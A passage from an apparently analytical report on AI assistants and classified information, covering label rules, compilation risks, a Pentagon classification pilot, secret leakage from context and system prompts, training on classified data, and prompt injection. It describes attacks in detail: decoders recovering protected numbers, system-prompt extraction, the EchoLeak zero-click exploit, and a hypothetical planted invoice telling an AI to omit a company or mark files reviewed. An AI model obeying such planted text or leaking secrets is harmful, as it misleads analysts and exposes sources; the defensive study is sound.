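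The whole context should carry the highest classification level and every compartment of the material in it, and so should the answer until a qualified person reviews it. Suppose the assistant retrieves one passage that is Secret and belongs to a compartment called HARBOUR, and another that is Top Secret but belongs to no compartment. The answer is then Top Secret and HARBOUR, a label that neither passage had.

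| Reader's access | Passage A: Secret, HARBOUR | Passage B: Top Secret | Answer: Top Secret, HARBOUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | No | No | No |
| Secret and HARBOUR | Yes | No | No |
| Top Secret | No | Yes | No |
| Top Secret and HARBOUR | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are only the access rules, and each reader must also have a need-to-know. A user in the last row may read the answer, but "no write down" stops her from saving it in an ordinary Top Secret folder, where people outside HARBOUR could open it. This holds even if the answer is only "two deputies", because the model might have worked out that number from either passage and the software cannot reliably prove which one it used.

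Human writers work under a slightly looser rule. Under section 2.1 of Obama's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), a person who summarizes classified documents must carry over the relevant markings, list the sources and identify herself as the person who applied the markings. If she used only an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report, her summary can be unclassified. Software can list the passages it retrieved, but under the order a named person must still take responsibility for the marking. A reviewer who is allowed to read all the sources can compare the answer with them and then lower its label.

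The strict rule is safe, but it quickly labels almost everything Top Secret. Suppose 2% of the passages in an archive are Top Secret, the rest are Secret, and each answer uses 20 passages chosen independently. About a third of the answers would be Top Secret, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is roughly 0.33. Earlier turns stay in the context, so by the tenth question the conversation would have drawn on 200 passages, with about a 98% chance that at least one was Top Secret. Real passages on one subject tend to have similar markings, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Still, reviewers who have to downgrade hundreds of such answers every day might start approving them unread.

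It is better to let the analyst set a maximum classification level before she asks. If she needs a paragraph for a Secret briefing, the retrieval program can leave out everything above Secret, even though she is cleared to read it. The program should apply both this limit and her own permissions before it ranks the passages. If it searches everything and hides the forbidden results afterwards, a message such as "20 found, 3 shown" reveals that 17 other passages exist. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes the decision about how much data to include as a Catch-22, because too much creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful.

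Commercial assistants follow a simpler version of these rules. Microsoft's Copilot checks the user's permissions on encrypted files, and new text takes the highest-priority label among its sources. Priority is a single ranking, so it can't represent a combination of compartments. If a firm ranks "Legal" above "Personnel" and Copilot combines a file of each kind, the result gets only the "Legal" label, and a lawyer with no right to see personnel files might be able to open it. Users can also override an inherited label, according to an older copy of Microsoft's guidance. Microsoft says Copilot Chat doesn't recognize labels on data from some outside connections. The pump maker can tolerate these gaps, but on a network with compartments each could cause an unauthorized disclosure.

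### Three harmless facts about a ship

The least upper bound has a blind spot, because it assumes that a mixture is never more sensitive than its parts together. Consider three unclassified records about a hypothetical frigate:

- A berth list puts the frigate at pier 7, where anyone on the waterfront can see it.
- A harbour schedule books two tugs for pier 7 at 5 a.m. on Thursday, without naming a ship.
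- A supply order asks for 45 days of food for the frigate, without giving a sailing date.

An assistant that retrieves all three can conclude that the frigate will probably leave before dawn on Thursday and be away for about six weeks. In wartime, knowing this could help an enemy submarine lie in wait for it.

Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), requires that the items already exist and be unclassified.

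Document-level permissions don't catch the problem because the software checks each file separately. A clerk may read the berth list, the harbour schedule and the supply order, so the software allows all three. Their combined label is also unclassified, since none of the files is classified or belongs to a compartment. Officials can't label every dangerous combination in advance either, because the 60,000 general reference files in the hypothetical archive described earlier could form about 36 trillion groups of three.

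An unclassified assistant could therefore produce classified information even if nobody typed any into it. If the clerk suspects this has happened, under the order he must protect the answer and send it to an agency with the authority to decide whether to classify it. The agency has 30 days to decide, and by that deadline the frigate would have been at sea for weeks.

Some people object to the compilation rule. An adversary can combine unclassified items too, as a study on the website of FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, points out, so classifying the result may protect very little. Another document that FAS hosts argues that officials should instead classify the particular items that give the secret away. That would sometimes be cleaner, but the tug crews need the harbour schedule, and most have no clearance. An adversary also needs access to the items before it can combine them.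 A foreign service might easily find the berth list but not the supply order, unless it got into an assistant that searches both.

According to FAS, the Navy has told its classifiers to consider compilation because its networks hold so much data. An agency could write rules for obvious combinations, such as a named ship with a time and a destination, and have software hold matching answers for review. These rules would miss unfamiliar combinations and stop some harmless answers. Businesses face a milder form of the problem. The blogger copilotatwork argues in *Copilot for Microsoft 365* that text drawn from several files can be more sensitive than the highest label on any of them. For example, a few travel bookings and a lawyer's calendar might together reveal a merger.

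### When the question is the secret

The analyst's question about the port director's deputies contains no classified document, but like any stored prompt, it shows whom the agency is watching. Section 1.4 of Obama's order lets officials classify information about intelligence activities, sources and methods, so the question itself can be classified even if every fact in it is public.

A series of questions can reveal more than any one of them. An officer might ask a public chatbot about the tides at one beach, the weight limit of the nearest bridge and the hours of moonlight in March. The answers are all in reference books and only the officer's interest is secret, but together the questions suggest a landing. A company planning a takeover has a similar problem if its staff research the target on an outside service, though exposure would probably lose the company money rather than endanger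 lives.

Internet searches also complicate the "no read up, no write down" rule. The rule lets a person with high access read material with a lower label. But to look something up on the internet, an analyst must send a query to a less protected system, and that query is a write down. It is safer to copy public reference material onto the classified network and search it there, so that the query never leaves that network, though the copies soon become outdated.

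The log has the same problem. If one file records questions from users in all twenty of the hypothetical agency's compartments, its combined label includes all twenty, and perhaps nobody is allowed to read the whole file. An agency can split the log by compartment and show security staff only the time and the user's name until they have a reason to open an entry.

### The Pentagon's pilot of AI for classification

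All of these controls depend on accurate markings, which the Pentagon admits it often lacks. Deputy Secretary Feinberg's memo of 5 October 2026 gives the department 180 days, until early April 2027, to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first finding that information needs protection, rather than a marking copied from an existing document.

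Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) reported that the Pentagon was already looking for software that would suggest classification levels, remove passages a reader wasn't allowed to see and stop people from sharing the wrong files. Earlier software struggled with context. In Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024), a Pentagon official gave the example of "kiloton", which could describe grain in an Agriculture Department paper and a nuclear weapon in a military one. He said newer models could learn the difference, but that was the project's own assessment of a proof of concept.

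Part of the new system deals with classification guides, which tell staff how to mark information about a particular programme. Many are on paper, and some allow the same information to be marked either unclassified or Top Secret without making clear which applies. An Air Force tool called Battering Ram digitizes the guides so that staff can compare them, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. It should help officials find contradictions, but a model can't determine which of two contradictory rules a guide's authors meant.

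The memo's wording leaves the software's role unclear. A "reference" could be a searchable record of decisions that people made, or a program that makes them. Under Obama's order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they delegate this power to may classify information originally, so a named official would presumably still have to approve the result. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately answer when asked which models the pilot would use.

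The case for automation is strongest for the paper backlog. At two minutes a page, one reviewer would need about 2,600 working years to get through its roughly 140 million pages. But a tool that was right 99% of the time would still mark 1.4 million pages wrongly, and it could repeat the same mistake throughout the archive before anyone noticed.

Over-marking keeps a warning from an ally or a soldier who needs it, and an assistant spreads the error because one over-marked passage raises the label of every answer that uses it. Under-marking can expose a plan or a source, and an assistant will show the passage to everyone its label allows. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce both kinds of error, and that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that software could misclassify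 material faster, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from separately declassified items.

Obama's order tells officials who are seriously unsure between two levels to choose the lower one. That rule is sensible for officials who over-mark out of caution, but it would be risky for software that handles millions of pages. If the software marks a document too low and a foreign service copies it, the agency can't get it back, whereas it can later lower a marking that was too high. The pilot could reasonably let software lower markings on old, routine records after officials have checked large samples. For anything about sources, current operations or weapons, the software should only recommend a lower marking and leave the decision to a person.

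## Whether a model can keep a secret it has read or been trained on

Some designers give a model sensitive material and rely on it to follow an instruction not to reveal that material. How badly this can go wrong depends on whether the secret is in the context, in a memory that a program saves between conversations, or in the weights because a developer trained the model on it. An agency can clear a context in a moment and delete a saved memory with some effort, but it may never get a secret out of the weights.

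### What harmless answers give away

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses to state a secret can still leak it. The researchers told eight commercial models to protect a random number of one, two, four or eight digits, then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. Some tasks required lists of numbers, and others were open-ended. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, in 160 attempts, all eight models refused.

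The attacker in this experiment sees only the model's text, as any customer would. It first gives the same model secrets of its own choosing and uses the answers to train a small second model, called a decoder, to predict the secret. It then runs the decoder on answers from a conversation whose secret it doesn't know. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per secret and task. They scored the decoder on a tenth of this material, held out from training.

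| Digits in the secret | Chance of guessing it | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Always right on six of the eight models |
| 2 | 1% | Always right on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | Right 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 41% of single digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 10% by chance |

These results are best cases, because each comes from the task and type of decoder that leaked most for that model and secret length. Requests for numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, and open-ended tasks leaked almost nothing. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the decoder had almost certainly seen all of them in training. The four-digit result is more impressive, because the decoder had seen less than a tenth of the possible numbers. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, never leaked more than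 chance when the secret had four or more digits.

The researchers think the number leaks because a model told to protect 47 also avoids writing 47 in an ordinary list of numbers, so someone who collects enough lists can notice that it is missing. When they put several numbers of the same length in the context, the decoder could recover only the protected one. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 64% of the digits right when the instruction to protect the number was long and emphatic, but did no better than guessing when it was one line. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording.

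Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the two models that barely leak and the other six. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more, so avoidance probably doesn't fully explain the leakage.

### Mutual information in plain terms

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a secret S and an output Y, it is

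I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

where H(S) is a reader's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, and H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equal odds. If a convoy will leave from one of four equally likely ports, the uncertainty is two bits. An answer that names no port but lets the reader rule out two of them leaves one bit, so it has revealed one bit.

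Mutual information is zero only if the probability of each possible answer is the same whichever port is the secret one. Any higher value means the answers depend at least slightly on the secret. A single answer may then be almost useless to a spy, but collecting hundreds can often narrow the possibilities.

Fairoze and colleagues report "channel entropy", their decoder's remaining uncertainty about the secret. For a two-digit secret, it starts at log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers reduced it to 0.54 bits in the best case, so they revealed at least about 6.1 bits, and a better decoder might have recovered more.

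The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and can query the same model at will, and if the instruction says which value to protect. The secrets tested were random digits, and nobody has shown that the method would recover text such as a human source's name or a paragraph of a report. Outsiders would find it harder to practise on a model that runs only on a classified network, though an insider there could do so every day.

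The researchers collected the digit results in April 2026, and several of the developers have since released newer models. More capable models leaked more in this sample, so the newer ones aren't necessarily safer, but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

### Saved memories

A saved memory goes back into the context, so it can leak in the same way. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of facts, such as health conditions and financial events, about one invented user. They then trained a decoder to tell from the model's routine answers whether a particular fact had been in the context.

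The decoder identified 64% of the facts that were present but also wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. In a more conventional check, another model reads the answer and looks for explicit mentions. When both methods made false reports 2.4% of the time, the decoder found 14% of the facts and the conventional check found 8%. The answers therefore leak a small amount of information that a reviewer reading the text would miss.

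Memories also create a problem for an agency because they carry material from one task into the next. If an analyst works on HARBOUR in the morning and drafts an ordinary Top Secret briefing in the afternoon, a shared memory would bring HARBOUR material into the briefing's context. The agency could keep a separate memory for each compartment or turn the feature off. Secure government systems often delete the questions and answers when a session ends, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

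The researchers also put a nine-digit Social Security number in the profile file of a personal-assistant agent. Neither of the two models they tested disclosed it in 350 direct requests each. With prompt injection, they extracted the whole number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 of 70 trials and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29 of 70. A filter that searched for the number in plain digits would have caught nearly all of the Claude trials but none of the Gemini trials, because Claude wrote it that way in 69 trials and Gemini never did.

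### Secrets in the standing instructions

Developers sometimes store passwords or confidential rules in an assistant's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested whether such secrets stay hidden, using 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models under one account. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and ordered the model to protect it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code.

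The agent got the exact code at least once from 296 models. It failed with 50, and the other 17 couldn't be tested. It also succeeded with four models released after the researchers had fixed their list. Of these 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, most often French. The agent tried French first and then concentrated on the models that hadn't yet revealed the code, so French isn't necessarily more effective.

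The "eight in ten" figure understates how well the best models keep secrets, because the list includes many small, old and role-playing models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the 50 that kept the code secret. Late in the study, the researcher steered the agent through more than 2,000 further conversations with the hardest models and obtained only one more code. Developers have apparently become much better at training models to refuse. But Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a model that withstood these attempts might fail against others. They also counted only exact copies of the code, so their figures omit partial or disguised leaks.

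The two studies rank some models in opposite order. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never output the code, yet Fairoze and colleagues' decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmless answers. GPT-5.4 nano output the code but was one of the two models that leaked least through harmless answers. The tests used different kinds of secret, so the comparison is rough. Still, a buyer who checks only whether a model refuses to output a secret could easily choose one that leaks it in other ways.

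### Why an instruction to withhold is not an access control

An access control checks whether a person is allowed to have information before releasing any of it, and asking again in another language doesn't change the result. An instruction telling a model to withhold a secret is just more text in its context. The model usually follows the instruction, but it has already read the secret, which can affect everything it writes.

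A secret that the user may not see should stay out of the model's context. For documents, the system can retrieve only those the user has permission to read. For passwords, the program that carries out the model's tool requests can store the password and add it after the model has written the request. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with software outside the model.

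The same principle applies when the user is allowed to see everything but the reader is not, as with a letter to a foreign partner. A human reviewer would catch an obvious disclosure in the letter but could not see the statistical traces that a decoder uses. It is safer to write the letter in a new conversation that contains only what the partner is allowed to receive.

### The plan to train on classified data

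In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had only read such data to answer questions. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the company's model would be trained in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first train on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

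There are no public reports that this training has begun. The War Department's announcement of its May agreements mentions only deployment, and Vincent's September article on the move away from Anthropic mentions no training on the department's data. On the unclassified side, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI won't use data from ChatGPT Mil to train its models. The department could keep a classified training project secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the training hasn't started.

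There is a good case for the plan. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* notes that such a model could give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, recommends training in two stages. Developers would first use unclassified text to teach the model the military's vocabulary and document formats, then train it on classified material inside an air-gapped system to teach it things like a rival navy's real capabilities.

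Retrieval can't fully replace training on classified data. It gives the model perhaps twenty passages at a time, too few to learn a pattern spread thinly over ten thousand reports. A few written passages also can't teach a model to recognize an unfamiliar submarine from its sound. If the only good examples are classified, a model trained without them will be worse at the job, and in wartime that could also lead to deaths.

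### What stays in the weights

Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar or the usual order of a report. But it may also learn to reproduce a distinctive or frequently repeated passage word for word, which researchers call memorization. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr, Rando and colleagues on extracting training data at scale from commercial models. A model can also state a fact in new words, so searching its answers for copied sentences won't reveal everything it has learned.

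The same weights produce every user's answers. Training on one report slightly changes a great many of them, and all the other reports change them too, so there is no separate entry for each report that an administrator could lock. Information about who is asking reaches the model only as text in its context. A rule to discuss HARBOUR only with members of that compartment is therefore another instruction to withhold. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the software company Unstructured, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets.

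Labelling becomes almost impossible too. If the hypothetical agency described earlier trained one model on its whole archive, the rule for mixtures would label every answer Top Secret with all twenty compartments. A model that answers from its weights can't reliably list its sources, so a reviewer would have little basis for lowering the label.

Suppose one HARBOUR report gets into the training data by mistake. Deleting the file from the data does not change the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to return to a version of the model saved before it trained on the report and repeat the training without the report. The agency must then do the same for any other model built from the affected one. For a large model, this could take weeks and cost a lot of money.

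Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, that train the model further until it stops producing the unwanted material. The model may still contain the information even if testers' questions don't bring it out, and later training can sometimes restore the model's ability to produce it. Similarly, in backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. Testing is also difficult because testers can check whether the model has forgotten a secret only by asking about it, so their questions may be as sensitive as the report.

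A developer can limit leaks in advance with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. In its strictest form, it guarantees that including or excluding one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. But if a source's name appears in 30 reports, the limit for all 30 together is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is no protection. Intelligence files repeat important facts, so this method would protect those facts least. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate.

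### Four ways to build it

An agency that wants a model to use classified material has several options besides training one model on everything.

| Design | Does it separate compartments? | How to remove one report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | No | Retrain the model | Every user's answers draw on every secret |
| One model per classification level | No, only levels | Retrain that level's model, and any higher one that used the report | All users at one level share its compartments |
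| Add-on weights for each compartment | Yes, if separate software controls who can load them | Retrain or delete one add-on | Add-ons may not work well together |
| Retrieval only | Yes, if the search applies each user's permissions | Delete the file and its index entries | The model learns nothing lasting from the files |

Using one model per classification level suits the Pentagon's existing networks, since its Secret and Top Secret systems are already separate. A Secret model would train on material up to Secret and run only on the Secret network. But this wouldn't enforce need-to-know, because the hypothetical agency's 3,000 users all have Top Secret clearances and would all share one model. It also depends on correct markings, and Feinberg complains of "incorrect classifications" in his October memo, as quoted by ExecutiveGov. If someone marked a Top Secret report as Secret, the Secret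 model would be trained on it, and correcting the label later wouldn't remove it from the model.

A developer can leave the original model unchanged and train a much smaller set of add-on weights, often with a method called LoRA. Fairoze and colleagues used this method to turn a small open model into some of their decoders. An ordinary program could load the HARBOUR add-on only for HARBOUR's members, which would be a real access control. If the compartment closed, the agency could delete that add-on without changing the others.

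This design becomes difficult to use when an analyst who belongs to three compartments needs an answer that draws on all of them. Nobody trained the three compartments' add-ons to work together, so the result is hard to predict. Covering every possible combination of twenty compartments would take more than a million add-ons. The agency would need only the combinations its staff hold, but that could still mean hundreds, each of which would need testing and updating. The design is promising for a few large compartments but probably unmanageable for many small ones.

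If the agency uses only retrieval, it never trains the model on its files. German describes how companies such as Unstructured and Ask Sage build retrieval systems for government, so that an analyst who covers Iraq gets a library with no reports from sources in China. These companies profit from the approach, and Ask Sage's founder puts the market at about $2 billion, but the reasoning holds regardless of who sells it. A report that reaches neither the context nor the weights can't appear in an answer, though anything the system retrieves can still leak.

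For most intelligence work, it seems best to train the model only for skills and have it retrieve secret material when a task requires it. Developers could teach it formats and vocabulary from unclassified text, or from material that every user of a particular network may read. Training on more sensitive data is easier to justify for a specialized tool, such as a sonar model used only by people already admitted to the programme that collected the recordings. If the department's planned tests on unclassified data show that training performs only slightly better than retrieval, the risk of putting secrets into the weights would be hard to defend.

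### The same problem with trade secrets

Memorization and leaks from the context work the same way whether or not the text has a government marking. Emily Harding, the former CIA analyst who called the choice of data a Catch-22, told German that perhaps 200 people in the intelligence community care deeply about this question, but that "millions" of business people will face it, with less at stake. A law firm that trains one model on all its cases, for example, could expose one client's strategy to lawyers working for that client's opponent, so it needs separate compartments much as an intelligence agency does.

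The digit experiments may apply better to commercial secrets than to classified ones. Our pump maker could give a sales chatbot its lowest acceptable price and tell it never to reveal the figure. That price is a short number, the instruction mentions it, and customers can send the chatbot as many harmless questions as they like. The firm should keep the price out of the chatbot's context and have ordinary software accept or reject each offer, though a customer could still find the limit by making repeated offers.

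Custom chatbots also expose confidential instructions. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, in which Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Many of those prompts probably contain nothing valuable, but a company that has put its pricing rules or a password in a system prompt should move them elsewhere.

The pump maker can decide for itself which of these risks to accept. It might train a small model on its own service manuals and accept the chance that a competitor learns its repair procedures. If last year's price list gets into the training data by mistake, the company can wait for the prices to go out of date. But exposing the name of a human source can endanger that person for decades, and an agency that trains a model on reports from several other offices can't accept that risk on those offices' behalf.

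## Hostile text in the material a model analyses

An intelligence agency often asks a model to read what an adversary wrote, such as intercepted messages, files from a captured laptop or a foreign ministry's website. A business also meets hostile text, mostly in email and on the web, but doesn't set out to study it. If strangers' emails become a problem, our pump maker can keep them away from its assistant and still sell pumps, whereas the agency can't keep the adversary's documents away from its model because those are what it needs the model to analyse.

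Such documents can carry a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted for the model to follow. An attacker can plant them without an account on the system, by writing something the model will later read. For example, a government that expects others to intercept its mail can put instructions in that mail from its own offices.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Many websites store their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In the attack, a visitor types SQL commands into an ordinary field, such as the box for a surname, and a badly written website passes them to the database, which runs them. Websites can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can't run the text as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010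 and is now rare.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models have no equivalent of this fix. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the documents as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the documents as data or train the model to put the operator's instructions first. Both make an attack harder, but they only make the model likely to keep instructions and data separate, whereas the database always does.

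He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work, and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

The post also relays a simple rule that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A business following this rule would give a model reading a stranger's email only the tools it would give the stranger. The rule is much more restrictive for an intelligence agency. A model reading a hostile government's letters should have access only to what that government could already see, but the analyst usually wants the model to compare those letters with the agency's secret reports.

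### A leak that needed no click

Aim Labs, a security research group, found a flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee a specially written email that caused Copilot to pass internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. The group reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was reaching customers by June, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. There is no sign that anybody used it before the fix.

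*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack could get past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for detecting injections. Per-user permissions wouldn't have stopped it either, because the attacker would have been using an honest employee's access.

Willison identifies three conditions for such leaks: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An AI assistant for intelligence analysts has the first two by design, and an air gap removes only the third.

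### How often injection works

Published attack success rates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 80%, partly because some researchers divide successes by attempts, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attack had to trigger a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. In one, an assistant marked an urgent email as read and left it out of its summary. The attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker with one try would probably do worse. But *Insights into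 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

Newer models resist human attackers better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models have failure rates below 1% on attacks taken from the same competition.

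OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat. Attacks in content that an agent was processing succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 3.77% figure is the relevant one for captured documents, though both GPT-5.6 figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

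Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a group of AI agents search for injections together and share notes. The agents had to make a model take a random, harmless action that the user hadn't requested. Using a harmless action tests whether the model obeys text in a document, because the model can't pass by recognizing and refusing a crime. Even the most robust models sometimes obeyed, and all of them resisted less well as the attacker became more capable. Models with published weights, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, did much worse. The researchers turned off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, so the results describe the model and not the whole product.

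A state adversary can test attacks on the commercial version of a model for months before planting any hostile text. The military version may differ enough that these attacks fail, but CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. The adversary can also plant many files. If each of 200 files had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Files that exploit the same weakness would tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be much lower.

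Hostile text can also make a model worse at its task even when the model resists the attack. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. A drop like this might be enough for an adversary who only wants to slow an agency down.

### A planted file in a captured archive

Suppose soldiers seize a laptop with 40,000 files from a militia that smuggles weapons through a port. An agency copies the files to its Top Secret network, and an analyst asks an AI assistant which companies made the deliveries. The militia had expected to lose a laptop, so it had planted an invoice among the real ones that contains instructions for any AI that reads it, in letters too small for a person to notice.

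The planted invoice has no effect until it enters the model's context. Retrieval selects passages that resemble the question, so the militia would write the invoice to match what an investigator is likely to ask. If retrieval instead chose 20 of the 40,000 files at random, the invoice would have a one in 2,000 chance of being selected for each question.

| Effect | What the planted text tries to do | On a connected system | On an air-gapped network |
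|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Extract what the agency already knows about the militia | The assistant may send the data straight out | No direct way out, but secrets can move to the wrong readers inside |
| Accuracy | Keep one company out of the summary, or blame another | Works | Works just as well |
| Action | Make an agent mark, move or delete files | Works through any tool the agent has | Works through any tool on the isolated network |

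The air gap hinders the secrecy attack most, because the militia has no way to receive anything. The planted text could still make the assistant copy an informant's details into a summary meant for a partner country, and an officer would then carry the summary across the gap. The labelling rule for mixtures should prevent this, since the summary would inherit the label of the informant's file.

The accuracy attack needs no connection. The analyst gets a fluent page that omits one company, and nothing on the page looks wrong. Models may also resist this effect least. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in synthetic documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. With GPT-4o, an older model, attempts to extract data succeeded in 40% of trials, and attempts to falsify the paperwork succeeded every time. With Claude Sonnet 5, the success rates were 2% for extracting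 data and 5% for suppressing information, but the average across all the kinds of attack was 10.7%, which implies that falsification worked much more often than the others.

The harm an action attack can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that sorts the archive might mark every file about one company as already reviewed, so that no analyst opens them for months. If the agent can edit the search index or a watch list, the attack could also affect the work of colleagues who don't know about the laptop.

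The militia takes some risk too. If a technician finds the hidden text, the agency learns that the militia expected the capture and which company it most wants to protect. David C also notes that attackers usually have to refine an injection and that their failed attempts can show up in logs. On an isolated network, the militia would never learn whether its invoice had worked. There is no well-documented public case of an adversary misleading an intelligence agency's model this way, but a successful one might well go unnoticed.

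### False material that gives no orders

The militia could get a similar result without hidden instructions by filling the laptop with forged invoices that name the wrong company. Forgers misled human analysts this way long before computers existed. The model would correctly report what the invoices contain, so training it to ignore hidden instructions won't help. The analyst needs independent evidence, such as port records or another source.

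The border between injection and misinformation isn't always obvious. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, draws it by authority instead of wording. It counts a planted claim as an injection if the claim is meant to settle a question that its source has no right to settle, and as misinformation if the source has that right. If the analyst asks what date an invoice gives, a false date is misinformation. If the analyst has told the model to rely on the agency's own shipping records, a passage in the invoice saying that those records are out of date is an injection, even though it contains no command. This definition is broader than the usual one, but it covers attacks that a search for commands would miss.

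States also publish false material on the open web, where chatbots may find it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. Some researchers suspect that it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for chatbots. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A study of four chatbots, published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network's sites.

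The two tests used different prompts. Some of NewsGuard's imitated a person trying to produce propaganda, which ordinary users rarely do. The Harvard study suggested that chatbots cite the network mainly when few reliable sites cover a subject, and not because Russia has manipulated them. Both tests are now more than a year old, and neither shows whether the false claims came from poisoned training data or from a web search.

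If a lack of reliable sites is the main cause, most users have little to worry about, but intelligence analysts have more, because they often ask about a village or a shell company that almost nobody writes about. An assistant might find fifty sites that agree because they all copied the same false story.

### What the defences cost an analyst

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on five models, using 90 cases in which an outsider tries to tamper with a task the agent is already doing. In one case, a buyer submits evidence for a larger refund than the order record allows. The table gives the average results for some of the defences.

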